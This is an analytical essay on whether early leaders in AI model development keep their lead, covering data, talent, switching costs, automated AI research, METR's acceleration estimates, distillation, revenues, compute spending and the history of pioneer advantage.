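The economist Joshua Gans shows that data can favour the firm that is behind, if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. Suppose that every tenfold increase in data brings the same improvement. A follower with a million conversations then needs 9 million more, and a leader with 100 million needs 900 million more. The leader still has the better model, but it must collect 100 times as much data to improve by the same amount. Developers can also use computing power to generate training data, so a follower with few users but plenty of money has a substitute for user data.

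Talent works differently because researchers choose their employer. Korinek and Vipra explain that researchers generally prefer a company with enough computing power for ambitious work and other strong researchers. The leader therefore attracts good people, who help it stay ahead, and a new company has to pay them extra to move. Skilled researchers also make algorithms more efficient, which saves on computing. This loop can weaken because people can leave and take what they know with them, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

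Switching costs help a leader keep customers even after a rival produces something better. A chatbot user may be held by little more than habit and a subscription, but a company that builds a product on somebody else's model can find it much harder to switch. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a company a deployer and gives the coding tool Cursor as an example.

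A deployer that runs one developer's model learns where that model fails and how best to instruct it, so adapting the next model from the same developer costs less. Suppose adapting that next model costs $40,000 and adapting a rival's costs $100,000. The deployer will stay with the same developer unless the rival's model is worth at least $60,000 more to it. If half of the saving from experience carries over to the rival's model, adapting that model costs $70,000, and it needs to be worth only $30,000 more.

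Xu and colleagues model how an incumbent responds when it knows that a competitor will arrive later. The incumbent chooses its fee and its openness, meaning the information, tools and rights it gives outsiders. Openness makes its model easier to adapt, but also makes it easier to switch to a rival later. If deployers learn little from experience, the incumbent does best to be fully open, charge a high fee and let them leave ("Harvest"). If they learn more, it restricts openness to keep them ("Defend"). If they learn a great deal, it lowers the fee so that they use its model heavily and gain experience that ties them to it ("Dominate"). It can then be more open than under Defend.

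An early lead in customers is therefore worth most where experience is valuable and specific to one developer's models. It is worth less where customers can reuse what they have learned with other developers' models. Xu and colleagues note that Cursor already combines models from several developers. But forcing an incumbent to be fully open doesn't always help customers. In the model, an incumbent that can no longer keep its customers has no reason to offer them a low introductory fee. It may raise the fee so much that they do less with AI in the first period, and this loss can outweigh the later benefit of easier switching.

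### Automated AI research

Better AI speeds up AI research, a feedback loop with no close equivalent among digital platforms. Korinek and Vipra argue that this loop may keep widening the leader's advantage, as long as progress doesn't become difficult too quickly. In the extreme case, a model that improves itself without human help could give its owner a large monopoly.

How much a general speed-up helps the leader depends on when it reaches each company. Suppose that Alpha is three months ahead of Beta, and that research becomes four times as fast for any company whose AI reaches a certain level. Alpha reaches that level on 1 January and Beta on 1 April. In those three months, Alpha makes as much progress as it used to make in 12. Then Beta speeds up too and stays three months behind, but the gap between their AIs is now equal to a year of progress at the old pace, up from three months.

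Suppose one competitor leads another by L months. If each speeds up m-fold when it reaches the same level of capability, the lead remains L months but comes to represent L × m months of progress at the old pace. If both speed up on the same date instead, the capability gap stays the same, and the follower needs less time to reach the leader's current level.

| Who speeds up fourfold, and when | Alpha's advantage, in months of old-pace progress | Months Beta needs to reach Alpha's present level |
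|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 |
| Each company on reaching the same level | 12 | 3 |
| Both companies on the same date | 3 | 0.75 |
| Only Alpha, a year after its speed-up | 39 | 39 |

Both companies could speed up on the same date if Alpha sold its best research model to everyone as soon as it was ready. Alpha therefore has a reason to keep that model to itself, although it would give up some revenue. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that AI companies already have internal models more powerful than the public ones. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI.)

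Speeding up progress fourfold would take far more than a fourfold increase in researchers' output. Capabilities depend on both the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress.

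Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and only the work increases, the speed-up in work has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes about four to nine times as much work. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough figure for the present is a tenfold speed-up in work.

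On the same assumption, the rate at which a developer finds improvements is proportional to the square root of its computing power for experiments. If Beta had AI researchers as good as Alpha's but only a quarter of the computing power for experiments, it would find improvements half as fast. Automating research would then make computing power a more important advantage, because every company with good enough AI could have plenty of researchers.

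### Evidence that AI research is speeding up

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's model scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible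 for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

This is good evidence that the research loop has started, but not that it is helping Anthropic extend its lead. METR studied only one company, and if every other company had seen the same doubling on the same date, Anthropic's advantage in capability would not have changed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic explained that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is accurate, Anthropic believes its rivals could still catch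 up by learning what it knows.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reads the speed-up differently in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024. OpenAI's pace of progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic caught up because its earlier and later paces were both slightly higher than OpenAI's. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four measures shows none.

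On this reading, Anthropic was a follower that adopted a successful technique about a year late, so its acceleration is an example of a lead shrinking. METR's estimate of AI's contribution supports the opposite conclusion, but METR also thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Both accounts could be partly right if a change in training methods started the acceleration and AI assistance sustained it.

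In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers later use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach it to solve problems. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

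A sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean that models' capabilities improve seven times faster. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, a difference due mostly to reinforcement learning. A Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), says that two broader capability indices don't show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss data. It also says that METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

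The break may also reflect OpenAI's recovery from an earlier problem. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the steep fall is partly OpenAI catching up, and it won't continue at that rate.

The loss data also can't be used to rank OpenAI against its competitors, because OpenAI measured its models on its own code. In December Anthropic published a loss curve in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). But comparing the two companies' loss levels would mean little unless both tested their models on the same text, and even then the comparison would leave out reinforcement learning.

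### How followers catch up

Imitation is usually cheaper than discovery. Suppose a leader tries 20 equally expensive ideas for improving a model, and one works. A follower that learns which one worked needs to pay for only one experiment instead of 20. Even knowing only that something is possible can help a follower decide where to look.

Reading published research is the cheapest way to learn. Korinek and Vipra report that most AI laboratories shared their findings about model design quite freely before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but that fierce competition has since ended this. They propose, among other remedies, making leading companies disclose research results. Companies still reveal some information voluntarily. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that publishing the loss data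 "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

Researchers who change jobs can pass on knowledge that no paper contains, such as which promising ideas failed and how to keep a huge training run from going wrong. A company can forbid them to take documents or code, but it can't make them forget what they learned. Knowledge spreads more slowly this way than by copying files, and only if people are willing to leave. If AI takes over most research, a leading company may need fewer people who know its methods, so fewer could take those methods to a rival.

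A follower can also train on a leader's outputs, a practice known as distillation. It sends many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model to give similar answers. The follower doesn't need to know how the leader built its model, and it gets worked examples without paying people to write them. The leader can hide its model's reasoning, block suspicious accounts or keep its best model private. But as long as it sells answers to the public, it can't guarantee that no competitor will collect them.

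Followers also benefit from more efficient algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level halves about every eight months, along with two similar estimates. At that rate, a laboratory with a quarter of the leader's training compute would have to wait two halvings, or about 16 months, to match a model the leader trained today. A laboratory with a tenth would have to wait about 27 months.

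Those waits apply if the poorer laboratory learns of improvements as they happen and its hardware and budget don't grow. Buying more computing power or distilling the leader's model would shorten them, while secrecy would lengthen them. More efficient algorithms let the poorer laboratory reach the leader's old level, which is enough for customers who don't need the best model. They don't close the gap at the frontier by themselves, because the leader can use them too and has more computing power.

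Diminishing returns to computing power also limit the leader's advantage. The scaling laws that guide AI developers imply that performance improves steadily only if computing power keeps multiplying. If, for example, ten times the computing power removes 11 percent of a model's avoidable prediction errors, a company that uses ten times as much as its rival makes only 11 percent fewer of those errors, and needs another tenfold increase for a similar gain. How much that gain is worth depends on the customers. A small difference could determine whether a model can finish a long task without a fatal mistake, and in a market where everyone buys the best product, it could determine which company gets the revenue.

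The search for new ideas also has diminishing returns. The leader has to find new improvements, and Cotra expects each one to take more work than the last. A follower can adopt the easier ones that the leader has already found. Even so, Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent Anthropic's progress from speeding up further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement.

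### When a lead keeps growing

All these forces come down to whether the leader gains more each month than followers recover. The change in the gap each month is

change in gap = leader's own progress − follower's own progress − progress the follower gets by imitation

A follower probably gains more from imitation when the gap is large, because it has more to copy. Suppose that each month the leader makes four months of progress at the old pace, while the follower makes one on its own and also copies a fifth of the gap. If the gap is 5 months of old-pace progress, the follower recovers 1 by imitation, and the gap grows by 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. If the gap is 15, the follower recovers 3, and the gap stops growing. Both companies then advance at the same speed, with the follower 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75 calendar months behind.

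If the leader doubles its pace to eight times the old pace, the capability gap settles at 35 months of progress at the old pace, but the calendar lead rises only to about 4.4 months. As long as the follower keeps copying a fifth of the gap each month, the calendar lead stays below five months, however fast the leader moves. The capability gap has no such limit, so a company could be only a few months ahead, as AI leaders often have been, and still have a far more capable system than anyone else.

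If the leader instead stays at its original pace of four but becomes so secretive that the follower can copy only a twentieth of the gap each month, the gap settles at 60 months of old-pace progress and the calendar lead at 15 months. In this example, the leader gains more by becoming harder to copy than by doubling its speed. But secrecy may require the leader to keep its best models off the market, and it would then have to fund its research without the revenue from those models.

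## What the AI market has shown so far

OpenAI had an early lead in AI but is not far ahead now, which suggests that early leads in AI don't usually grow. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and, four months later, GPT-4, the most capable model of its day. It still has over a billion users, but Anthropic now earns more, and Google has repeatedly overtaken it in capability.

### Who has had the best model

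GPT-4's lead was long by later standards. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, Küsters and Kullas (2026) revisit a study they published in March 2024 for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank. At that time, a year after GPT-4's release, versions of it still dominated Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard ranked by users' votes for the better of two answers. By November 2025, several developers had models that could compete for first place, each with different strengths.

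Epoch AI publishes release dates alongside scores on its capabilities index, so readers can work out who had the highest-scoring released model on any given day. The table covers 7 August 2025 to 28 May 2026.

| First place from | Model | Developer | Score | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 103 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 | 23 |
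| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 | 56 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | 14 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 | 14 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 | 49 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 | at least 35 |

OpenAI led for 257 of these 294 days, but by tiny margins. GPT-5.2 Pro beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.7 points, and Epoch's uncertainty range for each is more than 10 points wide. Without OpenAI's more expensive Pro versions, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have stayed in front until GPT-5.5 came out in April. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue during these months without ever ranking first.

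First place changed hands again in the autumn. On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, ranked Google first on the tester's index with a model that only selected users could try. Google had lost the lead by the time *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), from the same tester, appeared three weeks later and ranked Google's newest model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

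### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are a good test of how quickly followers catch up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. Epoch's previous analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a three-month gap.

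The size of the gap depends on how Epoch defined "significantly." Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. A model that is probably worse can pass that test. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average gap rose to six months.

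Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an example. It came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, higher than GPT-5's but not Gemini 3 Pro's, which was released the previous November. By the stricter test, it was five months behind at release. The lag then grew by a day each day until someone released a better open-weight model.

The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart, so the four-month figure seems to understate how far behind the followers were. Epoch also says its method may understate the gap because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because the leading laboratories don't always release their best models. A later estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind in October 2026, but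 it covered only cybersecurity skills.

Catching up technically has not brought trailing AI developers much money. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms, which include the makers of the strongest open-weight models, earned about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices and wary foreign customers may explain some of this. Still, a developer half a year behind seems to lose far more in revenue than in capability, as one would expect in a market where many customers want the best product.

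### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the same quarter, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, The Straits Times, 2026). Growth rates and half-year totals in other reports can be used to work out revenue for some earlier quarters.

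| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue ($ billion) | OpenAI's revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.4 | about 3.8 |
| First quarter of 2026 | about 4.7 | about 5.7 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | about 6.7 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 10.0 |

In one year, OpenAI went from earning about 2.7 times as much as Anthropic to earning about 60% as much. We would not expect this reversal if an early lead simply kept growing.

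Accounting may explain some of the difference. 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic counts its cloud partners' sales of its models as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some channels. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI might record $80. But accounting could explain the whole gap only if partners kept about 41 percent of all the revenue Anthropic reports, which seems too high.

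Anthropic's lead has also stopped growing in relative terms, with revenue 1.7 times OpenAI's in both the second and third quarters. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third, while OpenAI's rose from about 17 percent to nearly 50. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and more attention to AI agents, which automate work for customers. OpenAI was able to respond within a few months without being the revenue leader.

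OpenAI has kept its early position much better among consumers. 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, relays a report that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in October and that nearly 100 million people were paying for it. Consumers bring in about half of OpenAI's revenue, roughly $5 billion a quarter, or only about $4 per weekly user. OpenAI has started selling advertising to earn more from users who don't pay. By the end of August, less than 200 days after launch, the advertising business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

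### What the leaders spend

Revenue is supposed to help a leader by paying for the computing power behind its next model. Recent spending is consistent with this revenue loop. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, well over half of its revenue, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's computing bill has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

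But OpenAI can keep up with Anthropic on less revenue because investors cover its losses. In the third quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, so it spent about $21 billion. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's judgement that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability". As long as investors are willing to cover such losses, a company's lead in revenue does not give it more computing power than its rivals.

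Anthropic lost money on its operations too, though far less. It had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Nolan reports that the company mainly blames computing power it bought at short notice, which costs much more than power under long contracts. The quarter also included $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Leaving out those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic made a profit equal to 15 percent of its revenue, down from 19 percent. (Its net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor guide to the business, since most of it was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that can convert into shares.)

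To replace the expensive short-term computing, Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments for computing.

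Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Even with this much money, the commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast. If it does, Anthropic will have cheap computing that its rivals can't easily get. If a rival takes its customers, as Anthropic took OpenAI's position, Anthropic will have to pay for data centres it no longer needs.

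### Being first, being rich or something else

Being first explains ChatGPT's popularity but not how the companies rank by revenue. Wealth does not explain the ranking either. Google and Meta had far more money than OpenAI or Anthropic when ChatGPT came out, and they still have enormous budgets. The OECD says the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and expects them to spend $660 billion in 2026. If money alone decided the ranking, Google and Meta would be competing for first place, with the younger companies far behind.

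Google comes closer to fitting that prediction. It makes its own AI chips and owns one of the three largest cloud businesses. It has reached first place in capability several times but hasn't stayed there for long, despite these advantages.

Meta's money let it recover from a failure and get within a few months of the best models, but didn't put it in front. Meta built Llama, for a time the leading family of open-weight models, but Küsters and Kullas report that Llama 4 disappointed many observers. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, just below the 155.3 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months before. A poorer company probably couldn't have recovered this way.

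The order of revenues fits better with which customers each company pursued and how it reached them. Küsters and Kullas cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Claude had 42 percent of the AI coding market in 2025, double OpenAI's 21 percent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year within six months. Programmers use models heavily, can quickly see whether the code works, and have employers who will pay for them. A company could therefore earn the most revenue even if its models ranked second in general capability.

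Anthropic also sold its models through several cloud companies. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, had held it back, and that Anthropic had shown her how powerful it was to sell through several clouds (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). OpenAI's early alliance with Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, had paid for its computing but later restricted its sales.

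These explanations are easy to give in hindsight, and a handful of companies over four years can't show how much of Anthropic's success was due to good judgement and how much to luck. There is better evidence that developers needed a lot of money to compete, though money didn't determine which of them came first. Nearly every developer near the frontier has had billions of dollars to spend, either its own or an investor's.

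### Chips, clouds and cross-investments

Early leaders have held their positions much more firmly in the markets that supply AI developers. Küsters and Kullas put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 92 percent. The 92 percent figure traces back to a report on graphics cards for PCs, so 80 to 90 percent is a safer estimate. Nvidia also owns CUDA, the software most AI researchers use to program its chips, so a developer that switches to another firm's chips has to rewrite much of its code.

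Those shares date from 2025, and Google has grown quickly as a challenger to Nvidia since then. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equaled that of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips, double the previous quarter's total. Nvidia's share may therefore be falling, but even a large shift to Google would move business from one of the world's richest companies to another.

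In the second quarter of 2025, Amazon had 30 percent of the world cloud computing market, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent, a total of 63 percent. The OECD puts the top three's share in 2023 at 74 percent. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of the market, so they aren't good evidence that the leaders' share has fallen. Both also cover all cloud computing, most of which is unrelated to training AI models. Newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, give developers some alternatives.

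The same cloud companies own large stakes in the laboratories. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* reports that Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, which Google also backs. The laboratories spend much of this money on computing from their investors. If a cloud company invests $4 billion in a laboratory that spends $3 billion of it on the company's servers, the company gets the shares and $3 billion in extra sales.

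The paper argues that this circle inflated the value of AI companies. An investor that sells computing to a start-up has much less reason than an ordinary investor to want the start-up's computing bill kept down. Each funding round also started from the price of the last. By February 2026, Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $60.6 billion, using internal models. The paper concluded in March that such valuations were due to collapse.

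Anthropic's stock market listing has opened its ownership to the public, and most of the people who can now buy shares have no computing to sell. The company was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading in November, according to Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*. That is more than three times its February valuation. Customers are paying Anthropic $17 billion a quarter, so the money isn't only circulating between the company and its investors. The share price is still a forecast and could be wrong.

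Through these stakes, companies that were already rich can profit from AI even if their own models fall behind. Amazon's investment had grown more than sevenfold by February. Someone who held shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have owned part of both OpenAI and Anthropic without having to guess which would win. But ownership doesn't always bring control. Britain's competition authority dropped an inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025 after finding that Microsoft didn't control OpenAI in practice.

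### Falling prices and who gains from them

Competition between model developers has mostly helped their customers. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving each year.

The cost of a fixed level of capability has fallen even faster. Küsters and Kullas cite Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. They also cite Epoch AI's estimates of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the capability level. These figures track the cheapest model that meets an old standard, while the OECD's index covers the whole market, including new models that sell at a premium.

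The cost of a given level of AI performance sometimes falls sharply within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September 2026 and a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 30 September. 孙 reports that in OpenAI's results on a test of difficult software engineering, Sol matched Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task. A rival that had spent a year trying to match Astra's price would have been far too expensive again within a month of Astra's release.

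Some investors take such cuts as a sign that models have become a commodity, a product customers choose on price alone because every supplier's version is much the same. Tunguz (2026), in *A Change in AI Strategy*, reports that OpenAI cut the price of another model, Luna, by more than 80 percent, and that frontier models' share of usage fell from 53 percent in August to the mid-40s. He also reports that prices had fallen by 41 percent while usage rose by 50 percent. If both figures describe the same customers over the same period, their total spending fell by about 11 percent.

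The leading developers' accounts don't yet look like those of commodity producers. Price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Without them, revenue would have risen by about $6 billion, so customers got roughly a tenth of that increase through lower prices.

Customers' bills can rise even while prices fall. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and an AI agent uses many more tokens than a chatbot. If the price per token falls by 80 percent and a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. The OECD warns that this may be happening to heavy users. Processing the extra tokens also takes more chips and electricity, so price cuts that hurt developers benefit suppliers of computing.

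### How firmly developers hold their customers

Low prices would matter less if customers were stuck with one developer. Küsters and Kullas describe Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue's study of OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many models. In 2025, closed models got 80 percent of monthly usage there, although they cost six times as much as open ones on average. Customers often chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and better. Nagle and Yue estimated that these choices cost users worldwide $24.8 billion in a year.

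By July 2026, Chinese open-weight models alone had about 66 percent of OpenRouter's activity, according to the figures from Akimitsu cited earlier. Users' reliance on closed models in 2025 had looked like strong evidence of habit, brand loyalty or switching costs, but whatever kept them on those models didn't keep many of them there for long.

Evidence from OpenRouter can't settle the matter, because OpenRouter exists to make switching easy and handles only about 1 percent of the market. But large companies also seem to be trying to avoid depending on a single developer. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) reports that the share of enterprises using three or more model families rose from 68 to 81 percent. A company that already uses three can move work between them without starting again.

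Consumers may become harder for rivals to win over. Küsters and Kullas worry that people can't take their history with them when they leave a chatbot that has learned their preferences. OpenAI has also invited companies such as Booking.com and Spotify to offer their services inside ChatGPT. If people begin to shop and book travel through one chatbot, businesses will have to offer their services there, which will make the chatbot more useful. The first chatbots mostly lacked this kind of network effect.

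### What competition experts now think

In its 2026 assessment, the OECD describes leadership in models as "highly contested". It counted 9 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. It also plots each model's quality against its price and calls the best available combinations the AI Economic Frontier. The number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and these developers included both large technology firms and newer specialists.

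The OECD is more pessimistic about the rest of the industry. A handful of companies control the chips, cloud computing and data that developers need, and some of them also sell models and applications. They can favour their own products or give only certain customers access to the most capable models. The OECD expects these risks to get worse. It notes that competition in search engines and social media also declined gradually, so a few years of rivalry between model developers offer little reassurance.

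Küsters and Kullas reached similar conclusions when they corrected their forecast. In March 2024 they called the market for models "winner-takes-most", because training was expensive and large models had abilities that small ones lacked. In January 2026 they wrote that their concern about this market had fallen significantly, and that it had changed more than any other part of the industry. Their concern about computing power stayed high. They worry more than before about applications, because large technology firms are adding AI to products that people already use.

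They also warned that the improvement might not last, because the enormous cost of systems such as GPT-6 could concentrate the market again. GPT-6 Astra came out eight months later. Within three months Google had taken the lead from OpenAI on one index and lost it again, so the first models of that generation have not had the effect they feared. But very few companies could afford to take part, which is a different kind of concentration from having a single winner.

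### Four possible markets

Whether the present situation lasts depends largely on how much it costs to build a competitive model and how far models become commodities. Gahntz's four scenarios are based on these two factors.

| | Models become interchangeable | Models stay different |
|---|---|---|
| **Building one is expensive** | *Brent Crude AI*: a few huge producers sell much the same thing, and infrastructure owners gain most | *Big AI*: each generation needs more money and data than the last, and the leading developers earn large profits |
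| **Building one is cheap** | *Generic AI*: models resemble medicines whose patents have expired, and the profits go to applications and distribution | *Specialized Frontiers*: general models are much alike, but firms with their own data lead in particular fields |

The capital barrier separates the upper row from the lower. If it falls, a rich company today has little protection against one founded next year. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that it has already fallen, since the Chinese lab DeepSeek reportedly trained a model that matched OpenAI's best reasoning system for under $6 million in early 2025. Anthropic's chief executive had expected frontier training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by then or soon after.

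But DeepSeek matched a model that already existed, and staying at the frontier keeps getting more expensive. Anthropic now spends more than $6 million on computing every two hours. The barrier to entry seems low for anyone willing to stay several months behind but very high for anyone competing at the frontier, so the frontier belongs in the upper row for now.

The left column assumes that AI becomes a commodity, unlike the right, and the evidence so far is mixed. Price cuts, tiny differences in benchmark scores and customers who use three models at once all point to the left column. Anthropic's growth and adjusted profits point to the right, because customers wouldn't pay it $17 billion a quarter if a much cheaper model did their work just as well. The market at the end of 2026 is somewhere between Brent Crude AI and Big AI.

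The difference between those two scenarios is worth trillions of dollars to the owners of OpenAI and Anthropic, which investors have valued on the assumption that something like Big AI will happen. It matters much less to the owners of chips and data centres. Either scenario is compatible with the view that early wealth will decide who gains from AI, because both need more capital than a newcomer is likely to have. But today's leading developers would stay on top only under Big AI.

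### Applying this record to more capable AI

Four years of competition are good evidence that an early lead in models can disappear while people still do much of the research and developers sell access to their best models. They are weaker evidence about a time when AI does most of the research, because how fast the leader improves could then depend on models its rivals have never seen. No major developer has yet been through such a period.

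A small technical advantage could also become worth far more than it is now. Suppose a single mistake ruins a 100-step task. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes about 37 percent of such tasks, while one that is right 99.9 percent of the time finishes about 90 percent. The two models would score less than a percentage point apart on a test of single steps, but a company replacing a whole department would pay much more for the second. Anthropic's coding revenue may be an early sign of this.

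The public measures could become unreliable when they matter most. Epoch AI's index covers only models that outsiders can test, and revenue counts only what a developer sells. Epoch found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. If a developer comes to gain more from using its best AI than from selling it, it could pull far ahead while its published scores and revenue hardly change.

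## What happened to early leaders in earlier industries

The AI market is too young to show whether an early leader keeps its position for decades. Older industries have existed long enough to show this, and some also went from hundreds of competitors to a handful.

### Whether being first helps

A market pioneer is the first firm to sell a new kind of product. In the 1980s, most researchers found that pioneers did very well. Many used PIMS, a database of self-reported business data. In one such study, pioneers in consumer goods had an average market share of 29 percent, compared with 17 percent for early followers and 12 percent for late entrants.

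Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, pointed out that the database left out failed businesses. The database also relied on one person at each business to say whether it had been "one of the pioneers", and 52 percent of businesses qualified. A successful company can easily believe it was first if its earliest rivals have disappeared.

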